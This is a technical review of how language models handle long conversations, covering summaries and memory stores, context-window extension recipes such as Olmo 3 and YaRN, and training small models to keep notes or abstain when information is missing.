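LoCoMo and LongMemEval are two common tests of memory for conversations. LoCoMo has ten conversations, each spread over about 27 sessions. *AMA* (2026) gives their average length as 16,600 tokens, so most current small models could read a whole conversation without condensing it. The standard version of LongMemEval is harder, with a history of about 115,000 tokens for each of its 500 questions. *LongMemEval* (2024) tests five abilities: finding facts, combining sessions, reasoning about time, using updated information and declining to answer when the information is missing.

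*SUMONE* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used LongMemEval to test summaries written by a 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model before and after it was trained to summarise. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B answered the questions.

| History | All | One session | Several sessions | Time | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77 | 81 | 50 | 80 | 86 |
| Summary, untrained 2B | 43 | 38 | 51 | 38 | 24 |
| Summary, trained 2B | 47 | 48 | 41 | 36 | 43 |

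The summaries were about a tenth as long as the text they replaced, and even the better ones lowered the overall score by 30 points. Training helped most on questions about updated information, such as the corrected allergy, but the score was still half of what it was with the full history.

*Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (2026) tested a fact store that came much closer to matching the full history than those summaries did. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 65.8 percent with the full history and 62.8 percent with A-Mem, a system that stores and links notes. Accuracy fell more on updated information, from 92.3 to 75.6 percent, and on users' preferences, from 53.3 to 30.0 percent. The comparison with the summaries is rough because DeepSeek is far larger than the 2B model that wrote them.

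*LANTERN* (2026) compared the methods at the same length of 6,000 characters. A judge model checked whether 1,894 facts from 94 conversations were still in the shortened text. Summaries kept 63 percent, while systems that stored the history and searched it recovered 72 to 78 percent. These percentages measure what was available to the answering model, regardless of its size.

Neither LongMemEval comparison used an answering model with fewer than 20 billion parameters. A small model might lose less by switching to a summary, since it would probably do worse than a larger model with the full 115,000 tokens. Dennis and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for a small model. Theirs did much better with the full text, but that text was only about half as long as LongMemEval's.

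Keeping recent turns can work better than summarizing. In *Don't Scroll Back* (2026), recent turns scored 47 percent on recalling earlier information in workplace conversations, while two kinds of running summary scored 29 and 21 percent. The summaries did better in casual chats, scoring 49 and 55 percent compared with 30 percent for recent turns.

Tests of stated facts may also miss the harder problem of respecting constraints from earlier in the conversation. *Locomo-Plus* (2026) found that this ability collapsed as dialogues grew, while recall of individual facts held up. A model might correctly name the user's allergy when asked, yet suggest a sauce that contains the allergen.

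### Can a small model write the summary itself?

A small model can write a useful summary, but without training for the task it often leaves out too much. Zhang and colleagues tested this on web research and software repair, using a 2B model to summarise the history of a Qwen3.5-35B-A3B agent. They trained the summariser by hiding parts of an agent's history and rewarding summaries that helped another model reconstruct them, with a penalty for length.

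| History given to the agent | Web research | Software repair |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 52 | 63 |
| Recent steps only | 16 | 46 |
| Summary by the 35B agent itself | 44 | 56 |
| Summary by the untrained 2B model | 29 | 51 |
| Summary by the trained 2B model | 48 | 59 |

The trained summariser did slightly better than the much larger agent, and total costs were at least 75 percent lower than with the full history. But its advantage depended on the software running the agent. In OpenAI's Codex, the two kinds of summary led to the same score on web research.

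In *MemCollab* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B used notes from earlier attempts at programming problems. It solved 42.7 percent of new problems without notes, 65.9 percent with notes based on its own summaries and 74.4 percent when a 32-billion-parameter model wrote the summaries. Its own summaries therefore produced almost three-quarters of the improvement it got with the larger model's. A service could have a large model write the notes occasionally and a small one read them. *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* supports this division of work, since models could use a memory store that another model had built without rebuilding it.

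Extracting facts may suit small models better than writing a complete summary. In *MemReader*, Kang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model to extract notes and report that it beat a system using GPT-4o-mini in several settings. Their 4-billion-parameter version can also search older notes, wait for missing information or ignore small talk. Both models are for the developers' own memory product, so independent tests would be useful. *HaluMem* (2025) tested extraction, updating and answering separately and found persistent weaknesses in all three across existing memory systems.

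### When a wrong summary replaces the original

A wrong summary can be worse than no summary. Kwon (2026), in *Reclaim Evaluation*, gave models problems such as finding the total price of 7 notebooks at $4 each and 9 pens at $2 each. The conversation included a wrong subtotal of $27 for the pens, which made the total $55 instead of $46. In a new session, the model received only a short note from the first session and a message saying that the pens subtotal was wrong.

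When the note kept only the $55 total, Llama 3.1 8B never found the right answer, since no model can recalculate a total without the quantities and prices. When the note kept those instead, the model was right 99 percent of the time. More worryingly, the model sometimes answered when it couldn't know. It always declined to answer with an empty note, but gave a wrong answer 17 percent of the time when the note contained the wrong total. When the software required a number, the model repeated the old total in 49 percent of cases.

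Having a stronger model write the summaries fixed some of this. With summaries from LangChain, a popular toolkit, Llama recovered from the error 38 percent of the time when it wrote the summary itself and 88 percent when Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote it. With mem0, a fact store, Llama recovered only 9 percent of the time, and having a stronger model write the notes didn't help. Mem0's notes contained an average of 38 numbers that were not in the conversation. Some were correct calculations and others were made up, and the original prices were hard to find among them.

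MemAgent made a similar mistake when asked where a software engineer's employer was headquartered. It read that Tata Consultancy Services was based in Mumbai, but its memory was already full of entries about other companies, and the software cut off the new entry. A later update attached another company's location, Faridabad, to Tata. When the model later read that the engineer had worked for Tata, it answered Faridabad.

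Kwon suggests keeping the facts behind a conclusion and dropping the conclusion if space is short. This works only if all those facts fit. In a test with longer lists of prices, models recovered 88 percent of the time when the note held the whole list and never when it held only part of it. For the allergy, the note could quote the user's correction and give its turn number.

It is safer still to keep the original conversation outside the context window, where the software can search it. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) calls such methods reversible because they can recover a dropped detail to answer a later question. The summary can then be short, and errors in it can be corrected from the original.

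## Can training make a small model better at long inputs and conversations?

Training can make a small model better at both long inputs and conversations, but the gains are uneven. Developers can lengthen a small model's context window with less than 1 percent of its total training, though its maths scores may fall and much of the improvement is in finding facts. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on requests split across several messages raised its accuracy on maths problems presented that way from 60 to 79 percent. Teaching a small model to reason at length on only a few thousand examples can make it perform worse.

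### How developers extend a context window

Developers usually start extending a model's context window by changing its position encoding. They then continue training on a mix of long and short documents, and finally train the model to follow instructions.

Rotary position encoding turns pairs of numbers in each query and key by an angle that grows with the token's position, so the match between two tokens depends on how far apart they are. The pairs turn at different speeds, set by a number called the base. With a base of 10,000 and 128 numbers per head, the slowest pair needs about 54,000 tokens for a full turn. In training on inputs of 4,096 tokens, that pair turns by at most 27 degrees, but across 65,536 tokens it turns by more than a full circle.

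Raising the base slows the rotation. *Instella* (2025) describes a 3-billion-parameter model whose developers raised the base from 10,000 to 514,640, and later to 3,691,950 for still longer texts. With a base of 514,640, the slowest pair in the example above turns only 9 degrees over 65,536 tokens, which is within the range covered in the model's training. Another method, YaRN, mainly slows the slow pairs and barely changes the fast ones, which distinguish neighbouring tokens.

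The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) compares three ways of extending a model's context window from 8K to 128K tokens. Applying YaRN only to the full-attention layers worked best, ahead of raising the base of the position encoding in every layer. Sliding-window layers don't need their position encoding changed because they never compare distant tokens. With no change to the position encoding in any layer, scores collapsed on inputs longer than 32K tokens.

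Rescaling the position signal is not enough without training on long text. *EngGPT2* (2026) compares a model before and after such training, with the signal rescaled to allow 64K tokens in both cases. Before the training, the model lost accuracy much faster as inputs grew. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since the signal had to stretch 16-fold before the training and only twofold after it.

### The Olmo 3 recipe

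*Olmo 3* (2025) documents the whole process of extending a 7-billion-parameter model's context window from 8K to 64K tokens. After about 6 trillion tokens of ordinary training, Ai2 used another 50 billion for the extension. About 34 percent of these came from scientific papers of 8K to 64K tokens, and the rest came from short text used in the previous training stage.

Nearly half of the long text came from papers in which Ai2 had inserted exercises written by another language model. Some involved counting how often a word appeared, and others collected scattered mentions of a term into a quiz, a dialogue or a set of flashcards. Ai2 also packed the documents so that few had to be split, and blocked attention between unrelated documents in the same training sequence.

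The short text protects existing skills. In trials with 10 billion tokens, a mix with 66 percent long text lowered scores on short tasks by 2.5 points, while one with 34 percent lowered them by 0.8. The final run still had a cost:

| Short tasks | Before extension | After extension |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 59.8 | 54.4 |
| Code | 31.9 | 30.6 |
| Multiple choice, science and technology | 67.2 | 66.4 |
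| Multiple choice, other subjects | 78.2 | 78.2 |
| Questions with written answers | 71.3 | 72.5 |

On RULER, the extended model scored 91.2 percent at 8K tokens, 84.1 at 16K, 78.8 at 32K and 68.0 at 64K. By the 85.6 percent threshold, its effective length is only 8K, the same as its old window, though that threshold comes from a chat model and this is a base model. But it can now answer many questions about texts that were too long for its old window.

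Llama 3.1 8B scored 86.9 percent at 64K in the same comparison, after context extension on 800 billion tokens. More training may explain part of its lead, but OlmPool showed that extension can't fully make up for some design choices. On HELMET, the gap at 64K was much smaller, 40.2 to 36.8.

Developers have not agreed on a mix of long and short training text. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) reports that they tend to use 25 to 30 percent long text, but *Instella* used about 60 percent. *Training Long-Context Vision-Language Models Effectively with Generalization Beyond 128K Context* (2026) recommends long text alone for models that read page images as well as text. That choice lowered short-task scores by only one point, while adding 20 percent short data lowered long-document scores by two points.

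### Which long documents help?

Some long documents lack useful links between distant passages, so Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Which Long Documents Matter?*, looked for documents whose earlier text helps predict later text. They used another model to count the tokens that were much easier to predict with a long context than with a short one, and kept documents where these tokens made up more than 5 percent of the total.

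The researchers extended the context windows of Qwen3-8B and Olmo 3 7B to 256K tokens, training three versions of each model on 20 billion tokens per version. One version trained only on short documents. In the other two, 34 percent of the tokens came from long documents, which were chosen at random for one version and selected by this method for the other.

| Training text | Qwen3-8B, RULER at 256K | Qwen3-8B, short tasks | Olmo 3 7B, RULER at 256K | Olmo 3 7B, short tasks |
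|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short only | 67.4 | 63.4 | 43.7 | 62.1 |
| Short and random long | 73.1 | 63.4 | 53.1 | 61.7 |
| Short and selected long | 77.2 | 63.5 | 55.9 | 61.4 |

Training on long documents helped both models and barely hurt their performance on short tasks. The Qwen model did fairly well even without this training, perhaps because Alibaba had already trained it on texts of 32K tokens.

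Selecting documents mostly improved retrieval. In a separate test with Qwen2.5-3B, training on selected documents instead of random long ones raised the score for recalling facts at 128K from 62.8 to 83.5 percent. Scores on questions about long documents changed by no more than 1.1 points, and counting and variable tracking did not consistently improve.

After instruction training, the Qwen3-8B version with selected documents scored 35.0 percent on LongBench v2, compared with 33.9 percent for the version with random ones, a difference of about six questions out of 503. On MRCR, the scores were 25.6 and 25.0. Both gains are much smaller than a developer would expect from the RULER results alone.

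Ai2 tried a similar filter for Olmo 3 and found that it worked no better than a simple filter based on how well a file compresses. Jia and colleagues got nearly the same result when they removed both the highest- and lowest-scoring documents, as Ai2 had in some trials. Their gains came from keeping only high-scoring documents, which takes a lot of computation. Scoring all their candidates in full would take at least 10,000 processor-hours, but scoring only the first half of the usual span worked about as well and took less than half the time.

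### What long training windows can cost

*Information Abundance Paradox* (Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi, 2026) suggests that longer training windows can make a model learn less. If a fact already appears in the window, the model can use it from there to predict the next words, so it has less need to store the fact in its parameters.

In one study, researchers trained models with 20, 55, 259 and 750 million parameters from scratch on 10 billion tokens of long books. For each model size, they varied only the training window, from 512 to 32,768 tokens. On short tasks, scores for language understanding and multiple-choice questions peaked with a window of about 2,048 tokens, and prediction of ordinary text was best at about 8,192. Models of every size got worse with longer windows.

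The best window was roughly 16 to 32 times the average length of a test item:

| Test | Average length (tokens) | Best training window | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank, text prediction | 28 | 512 | 18 |
| LAMBADA, text prediction | 88 | 2,048 | 23 |
| WikiSPAN, text prediction | 504 | 8,192 | 16 |
| Multiple choice | 65 | 2,048 | 32 |
| SuperGLUE, language understanding | 135 | 2,048 | 15 |

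This rule is very rough because it rests on five results and each window tested was twice as long as the one before. The best window for Penn Treebank was also the shortest tested, so an even shorter one might have been better. If the rule held for chats of 4,000 tokens, the best training window would be 64,000 to 128,000 tokens, but the experiment did not include inputs of that length.

The drawback is probably smaller in practice, because developers usually save the longest windows for the end of training. For Olmo 3 7B, the extension made up less than 1 percent of total training. Uzunoglu and colleagues also compared short- and long-window versions of Olmo 3 and of Microsoft's Phi-3, and the long-window version did significantly worse in 20 of 23 comparisons. This is consistent with their explanation, but the long-window versions had also trained on different text. In Ai2's own tests,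 Olmo 3 7B scored the same on MMLU before and after the extension.

In a related experiment on retrieval, researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on exam questions, each with eight short passages. The passages were all relevant for some models and all irrelevant for others. Models trained with relevant passages did better than the others when given helpful passages, but 1.7 to 6.3 points worse when given none. They were also easier to mislead: the gap between their accuracy with helpful and with misleading passages was wider than the other models' gap, by 43 points at the smallest size and 18 points at the largest. Someone training a small model to use search results should probably include examples where the results are useless.

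### When long reasoning makes a small model worse

In the running-total task, thinking mode stopped earlier mistakes from causing later ones. A common way to teach a model to think at length is to fine-tune it on worked solutions from a larger model. Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Through the Valley* that training on too few of these solutions can seriously harm the model.

In one study, researchers fine-tuned nine models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on 8,000 to 220,000 maths solutions generated by DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. After training on 8,000 solutions, Gemma 3 1B lost about three-quarters of its original accuracy, and even Qwen2.5-14B fell from 50 to 45 percent.

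Training on more examples reversed the loss in all but the smallest models. Qwen2.5-14B scored well above its original level with 16,000 examples and reached 66 percent with 32,000. Qwen2.5-1.5B needed 32,000 to slightly exceed its original score. Even with all 220,000 examples, Gemma 3 1B scored 15 percent, down from 24 before the training, and Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 11 percent, down from 14.

Luo and colleagues think the models copy the style of long reasoning before they learn to reason well. After training on 8,000 examples, the share of replies in which Qwen models rechecked or reconsidered their work rose from under 5 percent to about 75 percent. In the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter models, these replies were about 2,000 tokens longer than the others. Each extra step can introduce a mistake, and rechecking helps little if the model can't detect its mistakes.

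A test of this explanation used simple sums with 5 to 15 operations, which require no special knowledge. Training on 8,000 examples lengthened Qwen2.5-7B's replies from about 600 to 3,600 tokens and lowered its accuracy by 30 percent. This fits the explanation, but the number of examples per update also varied, from 8 for the smallest training set to 128 for the largest, at the same learning rate. Updates based on fewer examples are noisier, so some of the drop in accuracy may come from these settings rather than the amount of data.

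The first round of training also affected how well three small Qwen models performed after reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and software rewards correct answers. Models that had first trained on 8,000 long solutions remained behind those that had skipped this step. Models that had first trained on 128,000 did better than both groups, and this held for the 0.5-billion-parameter model too.

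Thinking mode therefore works better when a model's developer has already trained it thoroughly than when it is quickly added to another small model. The tests covered only maths, so long documents or conversations could need quite a different number of examples.

Bansal and colleagues applied their brief query training to Qwen3-4B on parts of two long-document benchmarks. The training raised scores by an average of 12.6 points on LongBench v2 and 14.1 on ZeroSCROLLS. They found it a better use of computation than generating more reasoning, but the software has to repeat the training for each new input.

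### Training a model to keep notes

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces*, trained small models to keep a short memory during a conversation. They used a language model to split school maths problems from GSM8K into pieces and to check that nothing was missing or repeated. Their method needs only one to three hand-made examples, whereas the original sharded tasks took hours of manual checking.

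The method applies MemAgent to conversation. At each turn, the small model receives the question and one new piece, then rewrites a memory of up to 256 tokens.

In the snowball problem, the memory after four pieces might be "makes 20 an hour, needs 60". When the user mentions the melting, the model can add that to the memory. Its input doesn't include an earlier answer of 3 hours unless it wrote one down.

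The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen3-4B, the second with thinking on. Both trained only on GSM8K, but the tests included MATH500, a set of harder problems. These are the scores when the models used a memory:

| Model | GSM8K, before | GSM8K, after | MATH500, before | MATH500, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 19.9 | 79.9 | 33.4 | 55.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 37.0 | 87.7 | 26.0 | 63.8 |

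Luo and colleagues also trained versions that received the full history instead of a memory. When both kinds were tested with the full history, the models trained with a memory scored 15 to 36 points higher. The researchers conclude that learning to compress teaches a model to pick out what matters, and that the model keeps this skill when it no longer has to compress.

The gains over the untrained models are harder to interpret. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model did better on the harder problems than on the easier ones, which suggests that it had trouble with the procedure as well as the maths. Qwen3-4B could write only 1,024 tokens per reply. With a limit of 512, its MATH500 score before training was 5.0 percent, so many replies probably stopped before reaching an answer. Training may have helped partly by shortening its reasoning.

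The task is also easier than many real conversations because, as with MemAgent, the model knows the question from the start.

### Rewarding a model for waiting

Rewarding only correct answers can encourage a model to guess early. In *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) also rewarded the model for abstaining when information was missing. They split problems into pieces and gave the model the pieces over several turns. In about 10 percent of training conversations, they left out some of the pieces, and the model earned the reward only if it ended by replying "Abstain". In the rest, it had to give the correct answer once it had every piece. Training began with complete problems, then moved to problems split into two pieces and gradually up to five as the model improved.

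They used 1,000 maths problems and 1,000 programming problems and kept thinking mode off. The table shows scores on sharded requests before and after training. The last two columns are for tasks the models did not train on.

| Model | Maths | Code | Database queries | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 44.4 → 60.0 | 15.0 → 22.9 | 38.8 → 41.1 | 40.2 → 41.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8 → 79.2 | 31.0 → 41.2 | 38.5 → 65.4 | 35.0 → 49.3 |
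| Qwen3-8B | 72.8 → 82.2 | 35.0 → 44.8 | 46.1 → 63.2 | 48.5 → 52.3 |

After training, Qwen3-8B kept 75.1 percent of its single-message score when the pieces of a problem were spread over several messages, up from 62.6 percent. When a piece was missing, it recognised that it couldn't answer 73 percent of the time, up from 34 percent. Fine-tuning the same model on replies by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model, raised that rate only to 49 percent and left the first figure almost unchanged from before training.

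Training on some unsolvable conversations gives a model practice at waiting, but too many make it perform worse. Qwen3-1.7B kept 64.3 percent of its single-message score when none of the training conversations were unsolvable, and about 70.4 percent when 10 percent were. (The paper reports 71.9 percent because it miscalculates the share for database queries.) When half were unsolvable, the model kept only 27.4 percent, because it had learned to abstain on almost every problem, which is easier than solving them.

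Waiting for missing information is also less useful than asking for it. A model that replies "Abstain" to the snowball problem avoids a wrong answer, but a person would rather be asked "Does any of the snow melt?" The method rewards a fixed word, so a model gets no extra reward for identifying what is missing.

### Do the gains carry over to other tasks?

Training to wait carried over well to database queries in the two larger models, which gained 27 and 17 points without being trained on them. On tool calls, Qwen2.5-7B gained 14 points and Qwen3-8B about 4. Qwen3-1.7B gained only 1 to 2 points on either task, despite gaining nearly 16 on maths. Because it was the only model of that size, it is hard to know whether small models in general generalise less or only this one does.

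Memory training on maths also improved answers to questions about documents. Luo and colleagues cut documents from LongBench, an older long-document benchmark, into 10 to 14 pieces and gave them to Qwen3-4B one at a time. After memory training, its average score across five sets of questions rose from 41.7 to 54.9 out of 100. The test changed the subject but kept the training procedure of reading a piece and updating a memory. The paper does not give LongBench scores for the model trained on the full history, so we can't tell whether memory training carries over better than full-history training.

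Training the model to ignore irrelevant text helped even more. One version of Qwen3-4B was trained on conversations in which one turn contained the whole maths problem and the others contained random text from Wikipedia. It never had to combine facts from different turns, yet it averaged 59.2 on LongBench and scored 68.2 on MATH500, compared with 63.8 for the version trained on split problems. More of the benefit may therefore come from learning what to keep in the memory than from practice at combining scattered facts.
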